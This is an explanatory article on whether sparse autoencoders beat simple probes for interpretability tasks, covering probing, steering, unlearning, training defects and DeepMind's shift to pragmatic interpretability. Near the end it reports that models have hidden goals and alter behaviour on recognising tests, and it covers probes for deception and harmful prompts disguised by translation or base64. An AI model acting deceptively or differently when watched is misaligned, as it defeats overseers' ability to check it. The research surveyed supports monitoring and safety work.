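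The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose a method.

In one failure, a single latent classified sentences by whether they contained the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", yet it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was narrower than its label, and English examples could not have revealed this.

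Smith and colleagues summarised the study slightly more favourably, saying that SAE probes have an advantage when many labels are wrong and perhaps when data is scarce. The grammar dataset with the faulty labels gives slight evidence for the first advantage. Three language models, voting together, disagreed with a quarter of its labels. On the examples with disputed labels, one latent did considerably better than logistic regression, which had presumably learned some of the mistakes.

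Kantamneni and colleagues read activations from layer 20 because the baselines did best there, a choice that favoured them. If a concept is spread over many latents at layer 20 but sits in a few clean ones at another layer, using layer 20 hurts a probe limited to 16 latents more than one without that limit. Correcting for this seems unlikely to reverse such a consistent result.

### A small win for SAEs, and a better baseline

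Anthropic had reported a more encouraging result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They presented the work as preliminary. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included both synthetic prompts and a "human" dataset.

How the classifier combined information across a prompt mattered a good deal. It could read only the last token or, as in DeepMind's experiment, take the highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly beat classifiers trained on the raw activations on synthetic prompts, but did worse on the human dataset. The SAE classifiers' largest advantage came on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64,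 a way of encoding text as a string of characters. Their AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected a problem with the baseline. Taking the highest value of each latent across tokens, known as max-pooling, makes sense if each latent stands for one thing. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, where a single position usually has no clear meaning. If one token has the activations (3, −3) and the next has (−3, 3), max-pooling returns (3, 3), which neither token had and which may point in an unrelated direction.

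A fairer rival would also look at the whole prompt, but in a way that suits raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns two directions, **q** and **v**:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

Here **x**_t is the list of activations at token t. The direction **v** measures the property, as in any linear probe, and **q** determines how much each token counts. The weights a_t add up to 1, so the score is an average in which the tokens that matter count more.

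The researchers then found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. In a comparison on 60 datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. Adding attention probes to the baselines lowered this to 8.7%, so stopping at the second comparison would have made SAE probes look more promising than they were.

Similarly, an SAE had first revealed faults in datasets, but an ordinary probe then found them too. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that early findings in favour of SAEs were overturned, even in their own analysis, when they considered proper baselines. Part of the measured gain probably came from unequal effort, since a researcher may spend weeks adjusting a new method and an afternoon on its rival. They raise a similar objection to work by Gallifant and colleagues, who made several changes to SAE probes and beat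 the baselines on safety-related data, but only baselines that read a single token. They advise putting equal effort into the new method and the baselines.

That advice applies to critics of SAEs too. A researcher who improves the baseline until it beats the SAE, and then ends the comparison, has also stopped at a point that favors their view. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that further work on SAE probes might have changed the outcome.

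Their reply did not settle the bioweapons case either, because they had no access to Anthropic's data. They showed that a better baseline removes much of the SAEs' advantage on other datasets, but not whether it would do so on Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. The good result on translated prompts also seems at odds with the latent that could not recognise a living room in French. But Anthropic had trained its SAE on data with far more biology than usual, and its classifier could use many latents at once.

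### Steering, unlearning and deception

Probing only reads from a model. Two other studies asked whether SAEs were any better for changing what a model does.

The first was *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It starts from a list of concepts described in ordinary language and has a language model write training and test examples for each. It then tests whether a method can detect the concept in labelled text and whether it can steer a model towards the concept in long-form writing, which another language model judges. The competitors included finetuning and asking for the concept in the prompt. Some of the concept lists came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept on those lists had a latent that supposedly matched it.

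SAEs steered poorly compared with the simple methods. This arguably weakened the case for SAEs more than the probing results did, because steering had produced the technique's most famous demonstration, the Golden Gate version of Claude. But the test depends on accurate descriptions of the latents. If a latent is labeled "bridges" but responds to place names in general, the SAE fails the test even though its dictionary may contain a better latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought SAE steering close to the performance of LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, by using supervision to select and label the latents.

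Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried it on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model that guesses gets a quarter of these right, so the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older of their two small Gemma models.

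Their method sets a biology-related latent to a fixed negative value whenever it becomes active. In one example, a latent that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, with more than 99% probability. At about −20, roughly twice as far from zero as the latent's normal maximum, the model gave the wrong answer, C, with more than 99% probability, whereas one might expect a model that had forgotten something to be unsure. The intervention worked for only 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options.

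The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text change and those on ordinary text stay much the same. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers to unrelated questions on subjects such as history and geography, but it appeared to do less harm than RMU to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. The result is therefore mixed, which a one-word summary such as "negative" hides. Farrell and colleagues still concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a great deal before the approach could succeed.

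Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, used probes to detect deceptive behaviour, which was the closest any of the other groups came to the DeepMind team's goal. Smith and colleagues report that linear probes beat SAE probes on this task too. This matters because the harmful-intent task might have been a poor stand-in for deception.

### Where SAEs did better

The successes deserve the same scrutiny. In one, SAEs solved a real problem for a company. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it breaks. Benchify wanted tests without regular expressions (compact codes for matching patterns in text), but the model kept using them. Karvonen and colleagues found SAE latents for regular expressions and used them to steer the model away whenever regular expressions appeared.

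Marks wrote in a series of comments that the company had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers. The instructions were so long that fixing the regular expressions through the prompt made the model misbehave in some other way. Karvonen and colleagues also compared their method with detection and steering based on supervised probes, and the probes did worse. Marks thought the SAEs succeeded because good training examples for a probe were hard to get and because steering with the latents had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

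Marks welcomed the result as a milestone but doubted how widely it would apply. Marks thought collecting examples of regular expressions seemed "tricky and annoying" but not impossible, and put about 30% on the researchers having been unlucky with their probe data. Larger models might also follow the long instructions without help. A commenter asked why one couldn't just detect regular expressions in the output and have the model try again, which would need no access to activations. Smith and colleagues considered the case a real win, but in a rather niche setting and with a concept simple enough that an SAE could probably capture it easily.

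The second success came from image models. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, removed painting styles and objects from Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into a picture in steps. They trained SAEs on activations from all the steps. For each unwanted concept, they picked the latents that were much more active with the concept than without it and pushed them to negative values, much as Farrell and colleagues had done with text.

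The benchmark covers 50 styles and 20 objects. Its three accuracy scores measure how often the unwanted concept is gone, how often other concepts of the same kind survive, and how often concepts of the other kind survive. The table gives the average of the three for SAeUron and the two methods that did best on styles and objects apart from it:

| Method | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 97.85% | 83.69% |
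| ESD | 91.17% | 64.05% |
| SalUn | 90.57% | 94.28% |

Against nine established methods, SAeUron came clearly first on styles and a distant second on objects. It also needed less memory than any of them and held up better when the researchers removed six styles in a row or searched for prompts that would bring a removed concept back. Cywiński and Deja took the other methods' scores from the benchmark rather than rerunning those methods. They also trained the SAEs on prompts that named every style and object in the benchmark. Removal worked for some concepts the SAE had never seen, but less accurately. The result therefore shows what an SAE can do when its training data covers the concepts to be removed, and is weaker evidence about a general-purpose dictionary like Gemma Scope.

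The third success is hypothesis generation, which takes a set of labelled texts, such as customer reviews with star ratings, and looks for what in the texts goes with the label. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes Movva and colleagues' method. An SAE turns each document's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, into a few active latents. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict the label. Finally, a language model compares documents where a selected latent is strongly active with documents where it is inactive, and writes the difference as a hypothesis, such as "reviews that mention waiting for a refund get fewer stars".

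A linear probe would predict the ratings but could not supply the list. Peng and colleagues use this result to support their case for SAEs as a tool of discovery. Movva co-wrote both works, so this isn't an independent endorsement. Like DeepMind's finding about question marks, the discoveries were about a collection of texts, not a model.

### Why the missing successes mattered

Smith and colleagues did not think that any one failure was much evidence against SAEs, because the task might be badly suited to them and nobody knew in advance which tasks were well suited. A single success was hard to interpret for the same reason, and even several might not justify the resources spent on training and research.

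Smith and colleagues put more weight on the overall record. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines. This argument is about whether SAEs would transform most of what interpretability researchers want to do, the claim that Smith and colleagues thought best justified the field's large investment. A tool that beats the baselines at removing painting styles and avoiding regular expressions is useful, but a transformative tool should beat them at more tasks than that, especially with so many people looking for such cases.

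Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose a team starts at even odds that SAEs are a breakthrough. Suppose also that a typical task fails with probability 0.3 if they are and 0.8 if they are not. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After n failures the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{breakthrough})}{P(\text{no breakthrough})} = 1 \times 0.375^{\,n}$$

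One failure lowers the probability from 50% to 27%, which is a real drop, but success is still quite possible. After four failures, the probability is about 2%, or odds of about 0.02 to 1.

Successes update the odds in the same way. A success has probability 0.7 if SAEs are a breakthrough and 0.2 if they aren't, so it multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 3.5. If ten independent tasks produce three successes and seven failures, the probability that SAEs are a breakthrough is roughly 4%, because about seven successes would be expected if they were.

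### Failures that are not independent

The 2% figure depends heavily on the studies being independent, and the real studies had a lot in common. DeepMind's experiment, the main probing study and the main unlearning comparison all used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the steering benchmark drew concepts from Gemma Scope too. A general flaw in Gemma Scope could therefore make all four fail. DeepMind had found one such weakness, the lack of real chat data in training.

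The studies also had researchers in common. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both DeepMind's experiment and the probing study, and Conmy worked on both DeepMind's experiment and the unlearning study. People who work together tend to share ideas about which tasks are worth trying and how to use an SAE, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the results. All of these tasks also start from a concept that somebody has already named, so they test whether latents represent concepts crisply but hardly test whether SAEs will reveal something unexpected.

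One way to allow for this is to ask how many independent tests the failures are worth. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two tests. If ρ is 0, four tests count as four, and if ρ is 1 they count as one. With an invented correlation of about 0.56, they are worth 1.5. Using that number in place of n gives:

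| Four failures count as | Odds of a breakthrough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent tests | 0.020 | 2% |
| 2 independent tests | 0.141 | 12% |
| 1.5 independent tests | 0.230 | 19% |
| 1 independent test | 0.375 | 27% |

Depending on ρ, the same four failures can leave one chance in fifty or nearly one in five. Nobody can measure ρ for a handful of studies like these, so the table mainly shows why the failures shouldn't be multiplied together as if each were independent evidence. It also suggests that a test with other SAEs on a discovery task could be very informative, while a fifth probing study with Gemma Scope would add little.

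The overlap may not have been as bad as the invented figure implies. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs that another group had trained. Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAEs for the older of their two models. Reading, steering and unlearning also require different things of a dictionary.

### Results that nobody publishes

This reasoning relies only on studies that researchers chose to make public. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed at a practical task. One was the unlearning study. In the other, SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating geographic facts. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed three successes, each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

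Researchers whose sophisticated method performs worse than logistic regression often have little to write up. DeepMind published its negative result in an informal post, among findings the team did not consider a good fit for a paper, and a smaller group might not have published it at all.

With the invented numbers, if a team names one task in advance and succeeds, the probability of a breakthrough rises from 50% to 78%. If ten groups each try a task and outsiders hear only that at least one succeeded, the probability rises only to 53%, because at least one success would be almost certain with a breakthrough and 89% likely without one. Similarly, if outsiders hear only that at least one of the ten failed, the probability falls to 49%, compared with 27% after a single failure on a task named in advance.

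While SAEs were fashionable, publication probably favoured positive results. This strengthens the team's argument from the scarcity of successes, because few appeared even though they would have been easy to publish. Once well-known researchers had become sceptical, negative results became easier to publish and modest successes perhaps less exciting, so failures reported after that point call for more caution.

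Another kind of selection worked against SAEs from the start. Smith and colleagues looked for successes with clear comparisons to baselines, which was sensible because many early gains had vanished against better baselines. But a clear comparison needs a known right answer and another method that can attempt the same task. Detecting harmful prompts easily meets both conditions, but finding something unsuspected in a model often meets neither, so such a success could easily go uncounted.

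## Finding out whether the method, its current version or the test failed

DeepMind's sparse probes performed worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, but that result alone doesn't show why. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a bad idea, the team should stop working on them. If the idea is sound but the SAEs of early 2025 were poor examples of it, the team should improve them. If detecting harmful intent was a poor test of SAEs, the team should run a different test before deciding. Smith and colleagues listed four possible explanations and guessed that several were true at once. Apart from the probe on the SAE reconstruction, they report no experiment that would distinguish between the explanations.

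### Four explanations and how to test them

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even an SAE whose latents matched the model's concepts exactly might need hundreds of latents to reproduce the labels, and a probe limited to 20 would fall short. Smith and colleagues thought this could mean a fundamental problem, since safety teams want to detect things like harmful intent. If SAEs work as designed and still don't isolate such things, a team that wants monitors should stop working on them. But the label could also be at fault, because what counts as harmful depends on the values of whoever wrote the rules. That would justify a retest, though the linear probe generalised well, which is evidence against this explanation.

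A commenter on the post suggested testing how well probes predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of the benchmark labels. Suppose the model has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. An SAE that found this concept would be working correctly, yet it would lose to a probe fitted to the benchmark labels. If sparse probes caught up when predicting behaviour, the labels would have been the problem. If they needed several hundred latents to catch up, more than the 50 at which DeepMind stopped, the concept really would be spread out.

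Harmful intent may also be simple but the SAE may have learned its components badly, which would be a reason to fix SAEs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show how to locate such a fault in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They used artificial activations built from known concepts and tested on combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. They replaced the SAE's encoder, which estimates the active latents in one step, with a slower procedure that solves for them separately for each input. This procedure recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but fell short with the SAE's own dictionary. The main fault therefore lay in the directions the SAE had learned, and a better encoder could not make up for it.

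In a similar test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 features. Each activation was a sum of feature directions, as SAEs assume. None of the five SAE designs tested scored perfectly, so SAEs can fail even when that assumption holds. One design used a more powerful encoding method that chose latents one at a time. It reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

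The SAE may also lack some of the directions it needs, so that the probe has to approximate them with whatever latents exist. A direct test would take the linear probe trained on the original activations and split its score into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + b) + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The first part comes from the SAE's reconstruction and the second from the reconstruction error. If harmful and harmless prompts differ mostly in the second part, the SAE has dropped what the probe relied on. DeepMind's probe on the reconstruction did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, which is already fair evidence of this. A larger dictionary is the obvious fix, but much of the extra room goes to concepts the SAE already had. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues,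 2025) cites work by Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size stood for new concepts.

Finally, the dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as true ones. If an SAE has a clean latent for danger and an equally clean one for question marks, nothing makes a sparse probe favor the danger latent. In that case the SAE is fine, and the team should retest it with a person reading the chosen latents and deleting the irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues replied that they had in effect done this when they used latents to clean the data. That answer is incomplete, because they removed only the cues they noticed in an early version of the dataset. The final sparse probes still did worse on new sources, so they may have been relying on cues that nobody had noticed. The team could have checked for these by reading the 20 or so latents in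 a finished probe, which would have taken an afternoon.

### Defects that training causes

Researchers already knew several ways SAEs learn concepts badly, of which feature absorption is the best understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it stayed off for the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed that component from the latent's direction. So the "short" latent was supplying first-letter information that the "starts with S" latent was expected to supply.

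The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let **s** and **w** be perpendicular unit vectors, with **s** the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for everything else about "short". The activations for "short" are **s** + **w**. An SAE with separate latents for **s** and **w** reconstructs them perfectly with two active latents, at a loss of 2λ. An SAE whose "short" latent points along **s** + **w** also reconstructs them perfectly, but with one active latent, at a loss of λ. In the earlier example with colours, a smaller λ brought green back into the description. Here it doesn't help, because absorption gives a lower loss at every λ above zero. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries.

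Absorption could produce the kind of failure DeepMind saw. A latent for violence might be active on every violent training prompt but stay off for poisoning, because poisoning has its own latent. A probe that relied on the violence latent would then miss harmful prompts from a source where poisoning is common. Smith and colleagues report no test for this, so it is only a guess about DeepMind's probes.

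Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by changing the loss. In their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, a small group of latents has to reconstruct the input by itself, then a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and 𝓜 is the list of group sizes. Suppose the small group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If "starts with S" is active, the small group misses only **w**, and its squared error is 1. If it stays off, the group misses both directions, and the error is 2. Counting the sparsity penalty once, over the whole dictionary, gives:

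| Latents active on "short" | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 2λ | 1 + 2λ |
| "Short" only | λ | 2 + λ |

Absorption now lowers the training loss only if λ is greater than 1. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 40 active latents per token, the measured absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Training took about 50% longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%. Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda, concluded that such defects come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. They published the same month DeepMind announced that it was moving away from SAEs. Smith and colleagues also called the design an optimistic sign, but warned that fundamental and fixable problems are extremely hard to tell apart.

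The fix also worsens another defect, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, which is almost certainly true of any SAE for a language model. If a feature without its own latent tends to occur with one that has a latent, the SAE blends some of the missing feature into that latent, because this lowers the reconstruction error. In the example above, the small group can reduce its error on "short" by tilting the "starts with S" latent slightly towards **w**. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are very small SAEs, so they hedge a lot. Giving each group three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but absorption and hedging both remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a separate problem, a lack of consistency, in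 which two training runs need not find the same valuable features.

The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has held up only in part. Bussmann and colleagues relied on two scores that measure what happens when researchers switch off the latents tied to a concept, and Chanin later found both unreliable. At common settings, one of them, targeted probe perturbation, varied by 16–39% when Chanin changed only the random seed. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial activations whose true features are known, so their comparison didn't depend on such scores. Matryoshka latents matched the true features best there too. The design is therefore a real but partial improvement.

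Some apparent defects may not be defects at all. Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often look meaningless. The usual penalty does nothing to discourage them, because it counts only the average number of active latents. One latent that is active on half of all tokens costs as much as fifty that are each active on 1%. Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that rises faster for frequent latents:

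$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here ω_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active. With ω₀ set to 0.1, the penalty is 3λ for the single dense latent and 0.55λ for the fifty rare ones together. The new penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, but Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents was desirable.

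Their doubt was justified. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took a model's activations, removed the directions that the dense latents covered, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, so the original ones had come from the model rather than from a fault in training. Some of the original latents tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others were linked to how uncertain the model was about the next token. Removing these latents would have made the SAE describe the model less accurately.

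### Would a perfect SAE have won?

All of this assumes that better SAEs would have done better on DeepMind's test. Sam Marks of Anthropic doubted this in an exchange with the DeepMind team on X, which he copied into the comments on their post. Nanda had written that a complete and crisp decomposition "should have worked better". Marks replied that even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment tested a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks had never thought the arguments for that claim were strong.

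Nanda answered that the team had based its decision on all the evidence, including the growing list of SAE defects. Team members disagreed about how much the probing result should count, but Nanda thought the size of the gap between the sparse and linear probes mattered. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

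Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought that some of them counted against more than SAEs. When a simple baseline matches an SAE, researchers can learn that the SAE's success was less impressive than it looked, which lowers their opinion of SAEs. They can also learn that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than they had hoped, which lowers their opinion of the whole field. Marks gave three examples:

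- In an auditing game, investigators used SAEs to look for a hidden goal in a model, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Marks thought this counted almost entirely against interpretability as a whole.
- Linear probes found the same faults in datasets that SAEs had found. Reading what a probe responds to is arguably interpretability as well, so this mostly moved credit from SAEs to another tool in the same field.
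- Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words from the text also did well. The task had been easier than they thought.

Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that standard, DeepMind's result should make people less optimistic about interpretability in general. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the experiment, had already drawn that conclusion and moved to other work on model internals and evaluations. He still thought SAEs in particular had produced too little for the effort the field had put into them.

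Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the experiment jointly with Smith, took a more moderate view, comparing SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Such methods can give a quick first picture of a model or a dataset, but they leave things out and draw boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. Rajamanoharan was also unsure whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals or a lot of compute upfront. If SAEs are a kind of clustering, absorption is an inconvenience and the compute needed for training matters more, so Smith and colleagues suggested looking for SAEs of acceptable quality that take much less compute to train.

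Marks agreed with the comparison and had always used SAEs that way. Marks had not realised how many people hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model, and granted that those people had a lot to reconsider.

### When labels cannot separate two kinds of reasoning

The remaining disagreement was about where interpretability's expected value comes from. Marks estimated that only about 35% of it comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and Rajamanoharan attributed nearly all of it to such discoveries. Marks expected most of the value to come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no dataset isolates the part that matters.

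For example, a model might answer questions by saying what it believes, or by saying what it expects its user to believe. Both methods give the same answer whenever the user is right, so labels on those questions don't show which one the model uses. The gender-bias task has the same structure, because a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses can score perfectly by detecting gender. Marks and colleagues looked at the latents the classifier relied on, judged which ones concerned gender, and switched those off, all without examples labelled by gender. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work under that restriction, a type of network that researchers build around named concepts from the start.

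A commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. This is a good reply for gender, where counterexamples such as male nurses are easy to find, but a weaker one for what a model believes. To separate the two kinds of answer, researchers need questions that the user gets wrong and the researchers can answer correctly. They can write easy questions like that, but not questions at the limits of human knowledge, where the distinction matters most. A probe trained on the easy questions might also work on the hard ones, and DeepMind's linear probe generalised surprisingly well, but nobody could check its answers to the hard questions against labels.

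The success of word deletion made Marks less confident that the method would work on harder cases. The argument for the method is therefore still a reason to run a test, but it is not yet evidence that SAEs would pass one. DeepMind's experiment had thousands of labels, so it doesn't bear on the argument either way.

### What the replies leave standing

Marks's main objection holds for this task, where the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. It is less secure as a general claim, because a property can be stored as a direction and still be hard for a linear probe to read. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 numbers per token to recover the concepts, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000 numbers per token. So a good dictionary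 should beat a linear probe on some tasks, especially when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, though detecting harmful intent was apparently not one of them.

But the objection explains only why SAEs might not beat the baseline, and DeepMind's SAEs did clearly worse than it. Part of the gap came from information that these SAEs discarded and a perfect SAE would have kept, so Nanda was right to count it as evidence against them. The rest of the gap, which appears when a probe is limited to a few latents, could persist even with a perfect SAE, so Marks may be right about that part.

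Nanda's appeal to the whole body of evidence also stands, although some defects on the list are more serious than others. Absorption mostly results from how people trained SAEs at the time, and dense latents largely reflect the model. Missing features and the hedging they cause are more serious, at least for anyone who wants a complete inventory of features, because no dictionary is likely to be large enough to hold them all.

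DeepMind could have learned more with little extra work. It already had the prompts, the probes and the choice of layer, so it needed only one Matryoshka SAE for layer 20 and someone to read the latents that the sparse probe selected. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens, while each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 4 billion. If the gap had closed, the cause would have been the older SAEs or the misleading cues. If the new SAE had kept nearly all the information and its sparse probes had still done badly, the team would have had much stronger reason to think that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, and that improving SAEs further would not help detect it.

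## Deciding how many people and how much compute to move

DeepMind's team decided what to do about SAEs before it knew why they had failed. It could do so because a team can move only part of its effort, by taking some people off an agenda or by continuing to use a tool it has stopped improving. How much to move depends on how promising the agenda still looks, what else the same people could do, and how many researchers elsewhere are already working on it.

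### What changed in March 2025

Smith and colleagues cut back fundamental SAE research, their term for work on understanding and improving SAEs. They kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring strange model behaviour that nobody can yet explain. They were also pessimistic about transcoders, which imitate one step of a model's computation instead of copying its activations, and crosscoders, which work like SAEs but cover several layers at once. They expected none of the three methods to transform interpretability soon, and thought it plausible that none ever would. They still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem.

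Smith and colleagues listed the team's new directions (studying deliberately deceptive models and reasoning models, and comparing versions of a model) in a single sentence and didn't estimate their value. They argued at length that SAEs had become less attractive but gave little argument that the alternatives were better. A team needs both judgements to decide how many people and how much compute to move.

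They described the change as "for the moment" and gave two conditions for returning: an important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the core problems. They set no date for checking these conditions and no measure of what would count as significant. Matryoshka SAEs might already have counted as significant progress, since Smith and colleagues credited them with substantial progress against feature absorption.

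They recommended that researchers who stayed with SAEs spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the defects that hold SAEs back in practical tasks. They thought that in a good project, researchers would pick one known defect, work out why it happens, try to fix it, and check that it had shrunk.

The size of the move is unclear. The team did not say how many people changed projects, or how it divided its computing power before and after, in either the March announcement or a longer one that December. Nanda, who leads the team, has said that it spent most of 2024 on SAEs, which suggests that they took up a large share of its work before the move. The March post had eight authors, but that isn't a count of the people who had been working on SAEs. The December post does give the size of a comparable group, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic,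 which had five people. On a team of that size, one person changing projects would move a fifth of the staff.

The change also seems to have been gradual. According to the profile *Neel Nanda* from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers where Nanda is a mentor, Nanda had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, well before the harmful-intent results came out. In the talk *White-box Methods for AI Control* in late March 2025, Nanda was already discussing the fading enthusiasm for SAEs and a wider shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving practical problems.

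### The wider strategy of December 2025

In December 2025, the team announced that wider shift under the name "pragmatic interpretability". Google DeepMind describes it as a pivot over the previous year, so the decision about SAEs was part of it. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It would now choose problems by how much solving them would improve the outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It would measure its progress with proxy tasks on current models.

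Nanda said the team chooses projects through a series of filters. It starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well and keeps the problems it thinks have to be solved along the way. It then keeps those that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to work on, and finally those it can study on today's models. A project can pass these filters without being interpretability research. Once a project is under way, the team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develops something more complicated only if those fail.

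Google DeepMind gives two kinds of reasons for the pivot. Some are disappointments:

- SAEs and related methods still leave a significant approximation error, which shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the error isn't just interference between concepts the SAE already has.
- Networks often repair themselves. When a researcher disables one component to see what it does, other components may compensate, and the experiment gives no clean answer.
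- Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, and most existing techniques struggle with all of this.
- Networks designed from the start to be understandable have improved, but show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

The other reasons are new opportunities. Models had begun to behave in ways that safety researchers had previously only been able to theorise about. According to Google DeepMind, nobody before 2025 had observed a model changing its behaviour because it recognised a test, apart from minor cases. Researchers had also become better at training a chosen flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model so that they could study it while knowing the right answer. In 2023, a team that wanted to work on deception mostly had to study something else and hope that the methods would carry over.

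These opportunities would have been a reason to move people even if SAEs had met every expectation. One case gave both kinds of reason. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested was a new and important problem, and it turned out not to need SAEs, which take a lot of compute. The best method Anthropic's researchers found was a steering direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind admits that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

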